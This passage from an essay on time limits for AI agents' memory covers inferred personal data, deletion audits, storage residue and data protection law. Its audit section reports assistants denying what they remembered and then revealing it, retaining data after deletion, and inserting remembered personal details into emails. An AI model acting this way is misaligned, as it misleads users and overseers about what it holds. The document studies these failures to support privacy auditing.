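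### What the bound assumes

The bound holds only if the model's weights contain nothing about the user. This condition was in doubt well before today's language models. *Algorithms that remember* (Veale, Binns and Edwards, 2018) reviews attacks that recover personal data from trained models. In one, researchers reconstructed faces from a facial recognition system so well that skilled workers could pick the person out of a line-up with 95 per cent accuracy. An operator that trains on its users' chats therefore can't rely on the bound, even if its memory software works perfectly.

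The agent must also have no access to older copies of the information. An agent with access to the woman's mailbox can fetch a two-year-old email from her doctor. If the software dates the record from the day of fetching, memory will contain information far older than 30 days. Using the email's own date would make the stored copy expire at once, but the agent could fetch the email again at any time. The limit therefore has to cover the sources the agent can search, or it will bound only what memory adds to them.

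The lineage must be complete. If the software fails to record a summary's oldest parent, the summary gets a date that is too late, and everything written from it inherits that date. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with missing links suggests that even small gaps would matter a good deal.

A time limit bounds only what the agent's memory holds at any one moment. If the limit is 30 days, a thief who copies the memory once gets at most 30 days' worth of information. Someone who copies it every month for a year gets a year's worth, as does an operator that keeps monthly backups.

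### When the user renews the inference

Even with all these conditions in place, an agent can reach an old conclusion again from what the user says. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated 300 users with attributes from US census data, each of whom talked to an agent in 80 sessions. The software kept a record in both versions of the simulation, but the agent could consult its memory during the conversation in only one. After every fifth session, the agent's model tried to infer 24 attributes of the user from the full record.

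By the later sessions, the records revealed more about users when the agent had used its memory, and the gap generally kept growing. More than a third of these agents' replies repeated something about the user from an earlier session, often by taking it for granted. Users then confirmed it or let it pass, and the software recorded it again. To test whether this loop reinforces itself, the researchers edited the agent's replies for ten sessions. The model newly inferred 96 of every 1,000 attributes they left alone, compared with 58 of every 1,000 for which they had removed all mentions.

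In the pregnancy example, the agent might ask the user on 1 April whether she would still rather avoid long flights. If she answers "Yes, not with the baby coming", her message becomes a new raw record with its own 30-day limit. The bound still holds, because her recent input now reveals the pregnancy, but she might never have mentioned it if the agent hadn't brought up an old inference. An agent that asks users to confirm its conclusions before they expire creates the same risk.

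Simulated users did not escape the loop by refusing to answer. In a version where they avoided stating their attributes, those without health insurance declined to discuss it more often than others, and after a refusal the model's next guess leaned towards "not covered". Kaneko and colleagues got the best results by instructing the agent not to state, presuppose or ask to confirm personal attributes unless the user raised them first. This brought the records back to roughly the level of an agent without memory and kept most of the gain in reply quality. They kept every record for all 80 sessions, so they did not test how a retention limit would affect the loop.

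### How much the last 30 days reveal

The bound compares memory with recent input, so its value depends on how much recent input gives away. A limit does most against traits that show only faintly. Suppose a trait has two equally common values, such as leaning left or right in politics, and each day of a user's activity points to the correct one with a probability of 60 per cent, independently of other days. An observer who goes with the majority of $n$ days, where $n$ is odd, is right with probability

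$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{\,n-k}.$$

| Days of activity | Correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 7 | 71% |
| 31 | 87% |
| 91 | 97% |
| 365 | Over 99.9% |

With inherited dates and a 31-day limit, accuracy stays at 87 per cent however many years the woman uses the agent. With separate dates, the agent could keep a running count, such as "19 days left, 12 days right", and rewrite it every evening. The count would never be more than a day old, and after a year the agent would almost certainly give the right answer. Inherited dates would prevent this, because the count would expire at the same time as the first day it included.

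Real signals are rarely independent. If a user reads a conservative newspaper only because her employer pays for it, a year of her reading history misleads an observer about her politics at least as much as a month does. In such cases, more data improves inferences less than the table suggests, so a time limit also reduces their accuracy less.

Users reveal other traits in a single sentence. If a user writes "I'm HIV positive", a reader of the memory knows it for certain until the message expires. A limit cannot make that knowledge less accurate, but it shortens the time that memory contains it. If such remarks occur at random, once every $m$ days on average, the chance that the last $T$ days contain at least one is $1 - e^{-T/m}$.

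| How often the user reveals the trait | 7-day limit | 30-day limit | 90-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 2% | 8% | 22% |
| Once a month | 21% | 63% | 95% |
| Once a week | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The bottom row covers stable traits that are revealed again every week, such as when someone orders insulin or asks for the times of Sunday services. A 30-day limit has almost no effect on inferences about these traits. It is much better at removing inferences that are no longer true. If the woman loses the pregnancy in April and never mentions it again, an agent with inherited dates has no trace of the pregnancy by June.

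### Evidence on how accuracy grows

The best-known data on accumulation come from Facebook. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), a study led by the psychologist Wu Youyou, used 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a personality questionnaire. Predictions from their Likes correlated with their own answers at 0.56, while judgments by their Facebook friends correlated at 0.49. (A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement.) The University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection* reports how many Likes a computer needed to judge someone better than people who knew them:

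| Better than | Likes needed |
|---|---|
| A work colleague | 10 |
| A friend or flatmate | 70 |
| A parent or sibling | 150 |
| A husband or wife | 300 |

The average user had about 227 Likes. If someone had given that many at a steady rate over four years, a 30-day limit would leave about five, too few to judge their personality better than even a colleague could. A short limit could therefore remove much of what can be inferred about personality from Likes.

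A time limit could remove much less of what an agent can infer about politics. *Parsimonious data* (Kristensen, Albrechtsen and colleagues, 2017) matched the voting intentions of 659 Danes with their Likes for posts by parties and politicians. A person's latest political Like alone predicted whether they would vote left or right with 81.3 per cent accuracy, and two years of such Likes raised this only to 90.1 per cent. Predicting which of nine parties they would vote for depended more on history, with 43.9 per cent correct from one Like and 60.9 per cent from all of them. Everyone in the study had liked at least one political post, so a limit would protect people who seldom like such posts better than these figures suggest.

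There is less evidence from chats. *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) used real ChatGPT histories. *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the researchers collected over 62,000 chats from 668 people and inferred traits with up to 60 per cent accuracy. That is about 93 chats per person, but we can't tell from a single accuracy figure how accurate the model would have been with ten. The contrast between Zaman and Garimella's results and Kimi's fits the idea that history matters, but the models, users and conversations also differed, so history may not explain it.

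A longer history doesn't always help a particular model, either. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) gave GPT-4o Mini about 100 tokens of a conversation, about 1,000, or all of it (a token is a word or part of one). The model predicted personality less accurately from the longer inputs. Those inputs contained at least as much information, so the model must have used it badly, and a stronger model might use it better.

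An agent can also make up for a short history by asking questions. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) points out that a chatbot, unlike a reader of old posts, can draw out the information it needs. If an agent does this every month, a one-month limit on its inferences offers little protection.

### What happened when search engines kept less

Those studies concern what data reveal, whereas Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, examined what a company's service loses when the company keeps data for less time. In 2008 the European Commission's advisers on data protection urged search engines to shorten retention. Yahoo and Bing did so, and Yahoo later reversed its decision.

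Chiou and Tucker used data on searches by people in Britain. If shorter retention made results worse, more people should leave the results page for another search, so they measured the share of outgoing clicks that went to each search site. They compared the engine that had changed its policy with those that had not. These are their estimates for the shortest period they examined:

| Change | Retention in months | Effect on clicks to each search site, in points | Standard error |
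|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, December 2008 | 13 to 3 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Bing, January 2010 | 18 to 6 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| Yahoo, April 2011 | 3 to 18 | +0.01 | 0.12 |

None of the effects differs significantly from zero, but the Yahoo estimates are imprecise. Their standard error is 0.12, so they can't rule out a change of about a quarter of the average search site's 0.85 per cent share of outgoing clicks. The measure is also crude, and the study covers only the months around each change.

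The result is hard to apply to agents for two other reasons. The policies mostly aimed to make logs anonymous, for example by removing users' IP addresses, and did not necessarily delete the searches. Such measures may achieve little. AOL, another internet company, had earlier released the searches of 658,000 people under numbers instead of names, and reporters identified one of them, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches. Search also depends heavily on fresh information, whereas an agent is useful partly because it knows its user. When Yahoo returned to keeping data for 18 months, it said that personalised services needed more data on users' behaviour. The study is decent evidence that a company can sometimes cut retention by two thirds or more without visible harm, but weak evidence that an agent could.

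### Choosing the period

No single value of $T$ suits every trait. In the table of revealing remarks, cutting the limit from 90 days to 30 reduces the exposure of something mentioned once a year from 22 to 8 per cent, but hardly changes it for something mentioned every week. For the faint political signal, the same cut lowers an observer's accuracy from 97 to about 87 per cent.

The time limit can be shorter for sensitive items. *Forgetful but Faithful* describes a design in which each memory has a sensitivity score and a record of its origin, and the software can use both when deciding what to forget. An operator might keep information about hobbies for a year and health information for a week. Inherited expiry dates still work when limits differ, because a derived memory takes the earliest date among its sources.

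A conclusion is often more sensitive than the records behind it. An agent might classify a question about folic acid as shopping and keep it for a year, but classify "probably pregnant" as health and delete it after a week. The agent could then draw the conclusion again in any of the remaining 51 weeks. The effective limit for a health inference is therefore how long the agent keeps enough evidence to draw it, whatever the inference's label. To prevent this, the operator would have to score each record by what someone could infer from it in combination with the others. Nobody can do that reliably, so it is safer to set one default limit for all raw records and shorter limits for those that are plainly sensitive.

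Applying the limit to raw records has a high price, however. An agent with inherited dates would forget a peanut allergy 30 days after the user mentioned it. The natural exception is a list of facts that the user has asked the agent to keep. If $K$ stands for that list, the bound becomes

$$I(S; M_t) \le I(S; D_t, K).$$

Memory then reveals no more than the last $T$ days and the list together reveal. The list needs to be short, and she has to choose what goes on it, because a fact on the list can reveal more when combined with recent messages. For example, a note that she has stopped taking the pill would make a later question about nausea much stronger evidence that she is pregnant.

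The bound rules out helpful uses of a long history as well as harmful ones. For example, it makes slow patterns harder to detect. By the time the man in the earlier example is giving away his possessions in May, an agent with inherited dates has lost both his messages from January and its own notes on them.

### Why summaries expire early

Inherited expiry dates can make recent summaries expire early in software that feeds old summaries into new ones. For example, an agent with a 30-day limit might write a summary every week from that week's messages and the previous summary. The first summary, written on day 7, includes a message from day 1, so it expires on day 31. The summaries from days 14, 21 and 28 all build on the first, so they expire on day 31 too. The agent loses all four at once, including one that is only three days old, although it still has nearly a month of messages.

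If each summary draws only on its own week, the one from day 28 contains nothing from before day 22 and lasts until day 52.

Retrieval causes a similar loss. If a memory has $n$ sources whose remaining lifetimes are spread evenly and independently between 0 and $T$, its own expected lifetime is

$$\frac{T}{n+1}.$$

With $T = 30$ days, a memory written from four records scattered over the past month lasts six days on average, and one written from 130 such records lasts five and a half hours. A memory written from four consecutive messages on the afternoon they were sent lasts almost the full 30 days. The small windows that Ameur and colleagues recommend for limiting the damage from deletion requests therefore also make memories last longer under inherited dates.

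No design can fully remove the problem, because the age of the oldest message a summary draws on and the time the summary has left always add up to $T$. When $T$ is 30 days, a profile based on the last 30 days of messages expires immediately. One based on the last 29 days lasts a day, so the operator would have to run the model every night for every user. To rebuild profiles only once a week, the operator can base each one on the last 23 days of messages.

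## Checking that an inference is gone

Every bound on what an agent's memory reveals assumes that the operator deletes what has expired. The woman in the pregnancy example can't confirm that "probably pregnant" was deleted on 27 April, because she never knew it was stored. A regulator, researcher or auditor would have to check for her, and what they can establish depends on what the operator lets them see.

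| What the checker sees | What finding the inference shows | What not finding it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's answers | The agent still has it, or has worked it out again | The agent didn't produce it in reply to those questions |
| The visible memory page | The operator still stores it | It isn't on that page |
| The operator's deletion log | The log has become another copy | The software recorded a deletion |
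| Files, databases and backups | A copy survives | No readable copy survives in the places searched |
| Model weights | The model probably learned it in training, unless it is guessing | Very little |

In every row, finding the inference is much stronger evidence that it remains than failing to find it is evidence that it is gone. An agent's silence is especially weak evidence, since *MemCut* found that an agent can stop mentioning a secret even though a model can still work it out from the surviving records. Outsiders can usually see only the agent's answers and the memory page.

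### An audit of five commercial agents

In June and July 2026, Jarin and colleagues tested how much an outsider can learn from those two sources. They invented two people, each with 83 personal attributes such as blood type, immigration status and drinking habits. They chatted as these people with the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. In some accounts, the invented user mentioned the attributes in passing while getting help with a task. In others, the user pasted a document or email that contained both the attributes and phrases such as "remember this".

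The researchers then deleted the chats but kept the saved memories. They read the memory page, where there was one, and asked about each attribute in turn ("Do you remember my...? If yes, tell me exactly"). These are the results for attributes mentioned in passing:

| Agent | Attributes on the memory page | Attributes revealed by direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% |
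| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% |

On average, direct questions revealed 21.2 percentage points more of the attributes than the memory page did. The gap differed considerably between assistants. Gemini and Copilot showed none of the attributes on a page, so everything they revealed in answer to direct questions adds to the gap, while Claude had no gap. With pasted text, the average gap was 25.5 points.

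Direct questions missed some attributes too. The researchers also tried indirect prompts, such as a task that required the attribute or an urgent request to complete a sentence. Copilot denied knowing one user's date of birth, then revealed it when prompted indirectly. With its full memory, Replika disclosed no health attributes when asked directly, but disclosed them every time a task required them. The audit also showed that Gemini could include remembered personal details in emails to other people.

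For the deletion test, the researchers deleted the saved memories as well as the chats, waited 48 hours and asked again. The table shows the share of answers that revealed the attribute. The last column averages the results for direct and indirect questions across both kinds of account. The other columns cover only direct questions.

| Agent | In passing: memories kept | In passing: all deleted | Pasted: memories kept | Pasted: all deleted | Mean after deletion |
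|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Replika | About 26% | 13.4% | About 21% | 17.8% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 2.1% |

Deletion changed almost nothing in some Copilot accounts and removed nearly everything in others, so the mean of 10.4 per cent is not typical of either group. This looks more like deletion failing or running late in particular accounts than a steady leak across all of them.

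### How far to trust the audit

Delayed purging could explain part of the leakage. OpenAI allows itself 30 days to erase deleted chats, and the researchers waited only 48 hours, so the data may still have existed. The Gemini results also suggest a delay. Gemini's option for deleting all memories was unavailable, so the researchers could only repeat the chat deletion steps they had already used. Leakage still fell from 10.3 per cent to zero in one kind of account and from 21.4 to 7.9 per cent in the other, and an obvious possible cause is that more time had passed.

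If so, some of the gap between the memory page and the answers may also have come from recently deleted chats rather than a hidden store of memories. But a delay in erasing files doesn't excuse an agent that still uses them, and a user who deletes everything on Monday has good reason to complain if the agent repeats it on Wednesday. Asking the questions again after day 30 would distinguish slow deletion from no deletion.

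To exclude lucky guesses, the researchers gave the invented people rare attribute values and used a small language model, GPT-2, to check that they were hard to predict. This works well for a passport number but less well for relationship status or alcohol use, which have few possible values and were among the facts that ChatGPT revealed after deletion. The researchers describe no control accounts that had never received the facts, whereas Saleh and colleagues used such controls in their experiment. Guessing is still a poor explanation for the worst results, because ChatGPT also revealed ulcerative colitis and the approval of an H-1B work visa.

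Claude's lowest leakage rates are too small to be informative. GPT-4.1 graded the answers and agreed with human graders 99 per cent of the time, so a rate of 0.6 per cent could consist entirely of grading errors.

The audit also covered facts that users had stated, and all the chats had been deleted, so it tested whether a deletion command removes every copy. Under the forgetting rule, the chats would remain, which would make a correct answer about an inference much harder to interpret.

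### What stays in storage

A checker who can read the operator's files may find copies of an inference that questioning the agent would not reveal. This *storage residue* can remain in backups, index files, history tables and the free pages of a database, which the software has marked as reusable but not yet overwritten.

Embeddings are a common source of leftover data. To search quickly, many databases follow links between each embedding and its nearest neighbours. Removing an entry would break its links, so the software usually marks it as deleted and hides it from results. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) stored 5,000 Wikipedia extracts in the ChromaDB database, deleted 500 and read the index file directly. The database no longer returned the deleted entries, but all 500 embeddings were still in the file, practically unchanged. Another popular tool,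 FAISS, had no delete function for the type of index they tested.

The researchers then used a model that converts embeddings back into text. It recovered 25.5 per cent of the personal names and 46.4 per cent of the places from 98 deleted biographies. It also recovered half of the surnames and 28 per cent of the diagnoses from invented medical records. It recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes until the researchers trained it on medical text.

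A thief may be able to find a predictable inference without reconstructing any text. They can compute the embedding of "probably pregnant" and look for a close match among the deleted embeddings. Ameur and colleagues tried a similar attack, comparing each deleted embedding with the true sentence and 99 versions of it that contained a different secret. The true sentence was the closest match for 26 of 35 secrets.

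They also found that when mem0 deletes a memory, it saves the old text in a history table. In one trial they gave mem0 six messages, asked it to delete every memory about the secrets in two of them, and then read its files. No live memory mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still on disk. If the woman's agent used mem0 in this way, deleting "probably pregnant" on 27 April would remove the line from memory but save its text in the history table.

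A running session can also hold copies. In the tests in *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), deleting the stored record made no difference, and the item still appeared in the agent's answers, summaries, plans and cached data. Replaying the agent's steps without the item, combined with controls on what the agent could send out, reduced the leaks to zero.

### Why weights cannot settle the question

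Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that if the operator has trained a model on the user's data, a checker cannot confirm from the weights that the data has gone, even with full access.

Each training step is based on a batch of $b$ records:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\nabla L(x_i).$$

Here $w_t$ are the weights at step $t$, $\eta$ is the step size and $\nabla L(x_i)$ is the gradient for record $x_i$, which describes how the loss on that record changes with each weight. The step depends only on the average gradient, so different batches can produce the same step. In a model with a single weight, for example, two records with gradients of 2 and 6 produce the same step as two others with gradients of 3 and 5, because both pairs average 4. If the woman's chat is the record with a gradient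 of 6, the operator can write a training log that lists the other pair instead. That log would be consistent with the model's actual weights even though it omits her chat.

Thudi and colleagues call this *forging* and showed it was feasible for standard models and datasets. The forged steps match the real ones only approximately, but a checker has to tolerate small differences because the same computation gives slightly different results on different hardware. The same weights can therefore come from training with her data or without it, so an operator could claim to have unlearned the data without changing the weights. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an operator can support only the claim that it ran a particular procedure under outside scrutiny.

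(This limits proofs of absence. If a model recites someone's passport number, that is still good evidence that the number was in its training data.)

Later work suggests that tests of unlearning are fragile too. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes ways for a dishonest provider to pass the existing kinds of check and still keep the information. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can pass one test and fail another, so a provider can publish only the favourable result.

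Cryptographers have responded with *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let someone prove that they ran a computation correctly without revealing the data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes a scheme in which the trainer commits to a list of fingerprints of its training records, moves the deleted records to a second list, and proves that the retrained model came from the updated data. This proof covers only the new model. *ZK-APEX* (2025), which proposes a related method, states that an archived copy of the old model may persist and that erasing it is a separate problem.

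The same difficulty applies to the agent's memory. *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) explains that a deletion certificate for ordinary data can show at most that the holder deleted one copy, because anyone can copy such data without leaving a trace. Quantum states can't in general be copied, which makes stronger certificates possible. But an agent has to read its memory as ordinary text, and the operator can copy it then.

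### Receipts, keys and secure hardware

Since no one can prove that an inference is gone, the practical remedies are meant to make false claims of deletion harder. The simplest is a deletion receipt. The memory software in *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) tells each of its stores to delete an item, queries the underlying tables again, and issues a sealed receipt that reports success only if the item is missing from all of them. The check doesn't cover backups or copies on other machines, and an ordinary query doesn't return text left in the database's free pages. The software computes the seal with the installation's secret key, which protects the receipt against outsiders, but an operator with the key could issue a false one.

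Receipts and logs that certify a deletion must also avoid preserving the deleted inference. In *MemLineage* (2026), a design for protecting agent memory against tampering, deletion adds a marker to the log and leaves the original entry in place. The log contains fingerprints rather than text, but a fingerprint computed from a short inference alone could still reveal it, because anyone could compute the fingerprint of "probably pregnant" and look for a match.

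Cryptographic erasure, which Linera also uses, destroys the key to encrypted data instead of the data itself. Chakraborttii and colleagues' version handled 500 embeddings in 2.5 milliseconds and reduced the recovery of personal details to zero. It also produces a certificate whose signature covers the user's identifier, the numbers of the old and new keys, and the time. This proves that the operator declared a change of keys, but it can't prove that the operator destroyed the old key or had no other copy of the data. Chakraborttii and colleagues therefore overstate what the certificate shows when they present it as cryptographic proof of erasure.

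Chakraborttii and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings copied before the deletion stay readable. They also warn that a deleted key can survive in a free page if the software keeps its keys in a SQLite database. Unlike Linera, their method also leaves memories derived from the deleted item readable.

Secure hardware can provide evidence that the key was destroyed. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that even the machine's operating system can't read. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program and signs a report containing it, using a signing key that traces back to the manufacturer. A checker compares this fingerprint with that of a published program. If the two match, and the published program creates the encryption keys inside the isolated area, never exports them and destroys them on schedule, the checker has good reason to believe that the old backups are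 unreadable.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes this technique for a different purpose and notes that the evidence is only as strong as the hardware design, the list of approved fingerprints and the trust placed in the manufacturer. An agent adds another weak point because its language model has to read the decrypted memories. Unless the model also runs in the isolated area, the text of those memories leaves that area every time the agent answers.

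### Inspectors and planted test facts

An inspector with access to the code, storage, backups and key systems could examine nearly everything in the table at the start of this section. Xu and colleagues propose a strict standard for such an examination. The operator lists every path $p$ through which the information could survive or return, and the inspector measures the remaining influence $V$ under each form of access $a$ and at each time $h$ after the deletion. The deletion passes only if

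$$V_{p,a,h} \le \epsilon_p \quad \text{for every } p,\ a \text{ and } h,$$

where $\epsilon_p$ is a limit set in advance. The system must also still work and have kept unrelated information. If nobody has tested a path, the claim of removal is unsupported. This part of the standard matters most for agents, because operators tend to overlook paths such as caches and history tables.

Inspectors who search real memories for sensitive inferences create another privacy problem, which they can avoid by planting test facts. Ameur and colleagues used invented door codes. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) describes VeriFi, a system that lets someone who leaves a shared training project plant markers and later test whether the model still responds to them.

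To test whether an agent forgets an inference, the auditor should supply the evidence for it without stating the conclusion. For example, a test user could ask the three questions about nausea, folic acid and maternity leave without mentioning a pregnancy. The auditor must then confirm that the agent inferred the pregnancy, since otherwise finding no trace of the inference a month later would not show that the agent forgot it.

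The number of accounts needed is easy to estimate. If the operator fails to delete a share $q$ of expired inferences, and the auditor detects a surviving one with probability $d$, the chance that $n$ independent test accounts reveal no failure is

$$(1 - qd)^n.$$

If the auditor can detect every surviving inference, finding none in 60 test accounts would make a failure rate of 5 per cent or more unlikely, because the chance of seeing no failures at a 5 per cent rate is $0.95^{60}$, or about 0.046. Ruling out a rate of 1 per cent with similar confidence takes about 300 accounts. If the auditor would detect only half of the surviving inferences, both numbers of accounts roughly double. The calculation also assumes that the operator can't recognise the test accounts and treat them better. Accounts in which real users have agreed to plant evidence would be harder to recognise.

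### What an expired inference adds

Anyone checking a deletion must be able to identify what was deleted. Nobody outside the company can identify an expired inference, so the operator has to keep a register of the inferences its agents write. Each entry needs an identifier, the date of writing, the deadline, the lineage and the time of deletion, but not the inference itself. *Always-On Agents* finds that companies' public interfaces currently give little information about where derived memories came from.

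A register is reliable only if its entries are labeled correctly. If the software records "probably pregnant" as something the user said, rather than as an inference, the entry never gets a deadline for deletion. Inspectors can test for this by taking a sample of entries labeled as user statements and asking the operator for the source message behind each one.

An expired inference, unlike a deleted file, has no exact wording to look for, so inspectors also have to search by meaning and trace its lineage.

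The hardest part is telling a surviving inference from a new one. Suppose an auditor asks the agent on 28 April whether the user might be pregnant, and it answers "probably". The agent may have just inferred this again from the user's three questions, which are still in the chat history. To find out, the auditor needs a second account with the same three questions, where the agent never wrote down the inference. If both agents give the same answer to the direct question, but only the first brings up a baby when asked for holiday ideas, a copy has probably survived. On test accounts, the auditor can more simply delete the questions too, wait until the operator has had time to purge them, and check whether the agent's answers still suggest a pregnancy.

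Comparison with a twin follows the idea behind *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, which requires that nobody can distinguish a system that has deleted the data from one that never received it. The operator's register would fail this standard because it reveals that an inference about the woman once existed. In *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, Godin and Lamontagne (2022) argue that the standard combines two separate aims, deletion and secrecy about what was deleted, and they define deletion without requiring secrecy. An auditable forgetting rule would need a definition closer to theirs.

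A deletion needs more than one check. Saleh and colleagues compare an agent's memory before a deletion, just after it and after the agent has written new memories. If "probably pregnant" reappears on 3 May, whether the operator broke the rule depends on what the agent wrote it from. If the agent used only her three questions, the line is a new inference with a new deadline, but if it used the holiday line of 15 April, the deletion missed a descendant.

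An auditor's questions can recreate the inference they are meant to check for. Asking an agent whether its user is pregnant puts the word "pregnant" in the chat history, where the agent may later find it and write a new memory from it. The auditor should therefore ask in a disposable copy of the account or prevent the agent from saving anything during the test.

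## What data protection law says about inferred data

Neither the EU nor California sets a deadline for an agent's operator to delete an inference such as "probably pregnant". But both already require parts of the forgetting rule, and EU law may sometimes be stricter because it can require immediate deletion.

### The EU's limit on storage

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers *personal data*, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under Article 5(1)(e), a company may keep such data in a form that identifies the person only as long as its purposes require. Article 17 lets people demand erasure, for instance when the company no longer needs the data, when they withdraw their consent, or when the company had no right to process the data. The company must erase the data in these cases even without a request. In a 2024 case about the Hungarian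 municipality of Újpest, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that a regulator can order the erasure of unlawfully processed data even if nobody has asked for it. Erasure without a request matters for inferences because users often don't know that the inferences exist.

This is in effect a retention limit with no fixed period, and a period is hard to set for an agent. A shop that needs an address to deliver a parcel no longer needs it once the parcel has arrived and the time for returns has passed. A personal agent's purpose is to be useful to its user, which has no natural end. The operator can argue that it needs every note about the woman for as long as she has an account. A regulator could answer that Article 5 also requires purposes to be specific and that "personalisation" is not specific, but it would have to argue this case by case.

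### Whether a conclusion is personal data

These duties apply to an inference only if it is personal data, a term the Court of Justice (CJEU) at first interpreted narrowly. In *Joined Cases C‑141/12 and C‑372/12* (2014), usually called *YS*, applicants for residence permits in the Netherlands had asked to see the internal documents in which officials analysed their cases. The court held that the facts about an applicant were personal data but the legal analysis was not. Clover, a lawyer, notes that this is so even when the analysis contains the applicant's name, date of birth and nationality. The court reasoned that people have a right of access so that they can check their data and have errors corrected, and that an applicant can't correct a legal argument in this way. Korff (2014), a professor of international law, objected that the court had wrongly treated privacy as the only aim of data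 protection.

A later case makes it hard to argue that an agent's conclusion is like that legal analysis and so falls outside the GDPR. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked for his script. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 20 December 2017, C-434/16, Nowak*, the court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data. It reasoned that the term includes opinions and assessments if their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. "Probably pregnant" easily meets that test, since it describes the woman and the agent uses it to decide how to treat her.

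In *Nowak*, the court also remarked that once nobody can challenge the exam result, there is in principle no further need to keep the script and comments in identifiable form, and the candidate can ask for their destruction. On this view, an assessment is needed only while the decision it served can still be challenged. An agent's picture of its user is never final, so this reasoning sets no clear point for deleting it.

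The third case, *OT* (2022), concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which an authority published officials' declarations of interests online, including the name of a spouse or partner. Readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name. The court therefore held that publishing the name counted as processing sensitive data, which Article 9 forbids unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it similarly held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even though the customer may be buying for someone else.

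The line "probably pregnant" is therefore very likely health data from the moment the agent writes it, whether or not it is true. If the operator has neither explicit consent nor another exception, it must erase the line at once rather than wait until 27 April. A statute with a 30-day limit would need to state that the limit does not permit operators to keep such a line for 30 days.

Her question about folic acid may be health data too. EU law comes closer than the forgetting rule to dealing with re-derivation, because it can protect the evidence as strictly as the conclusion. But a great deal of ordinary conversation then becomes sensitive. A request for low-salt recipes may reveal something about someone's blood pressure, and the three judgments give little guidance on such weak deductions.

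### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that European law treats inferences as "economy class" personal data, with weaker protection than other personal data. Most rights work better on the data that goes into an inference than on the inference itself. The right to take one's data to another company, for example, covers only what the person provided. The right to correction is of little use against a prediction that nobody can yet verify. Wachter and Mittelstadt read *YS* and *Nowak* as leaving the quality of a decision-maker's reasoning to other areas of law. A company could therefore handle its input data properly and still draw unfounded or intrusive conclusions from it.

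Their remedy covers high-risk inferences, which are those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, or that are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain:

1. why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision;
3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

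The person affected could then challenge an inference as unreasonable.

One reply is that the law already does much of this. Dara Hallinan and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2020 that the GDPR's accuracy principle applies to opinions as well as facts. If they are right, a company that holds a baseless guess about someone already breaches it. *OT*, decided after Wachter and Mittelstadt's paper, also gave some inferences the law's strongest protection.

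Other critics object that data protection already covers too much. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that regulators' interpretations have turned the GDPR into a "law of everything", a phrase the legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova made well known. A duty to justify individual inferences would add to the burden. GPT-5.5 inferred an average of 125 attributes per user in the pilot described earlier, and no company would write that many justifications for each customer. A deadline for deleting inferences is cruder but takes much less work, because software can check whether the date has passed.

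The two ideas also address different problems. A right to reasonable inferences would mainly remove conclusions the agent should never have drawn. It would let the operator keep "probably pregnant", which was a reasonable inference on the invented odds used earlier.

### California: a right to see, but perhaps not to delete

California's law is clearer than the GDPR that inferences are personal information. Its examples of personal information include inferences that a business draws from other personal information to profile someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or attitudes. *Opinion No. 20-303* (Bonta and Lee, 2022), the state attorney general's formal view of the law, concluded that a business must show people these inferences on request, including those it generated itself. A business can withhold an inference if it can show that the inference is a trade secret. The algorithm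 behind an inference may well be a trade secret, but the law requires a business to disclose only the inference.

The opinion excludes inferences that aren't used to build a profile, such as a longer postcode that a business works out for one delivery and then deletes. It almost certainly covers inferred pregnancy, which a footnote lists among the inferences that can be especially painful for people when they are wrong or out of date.

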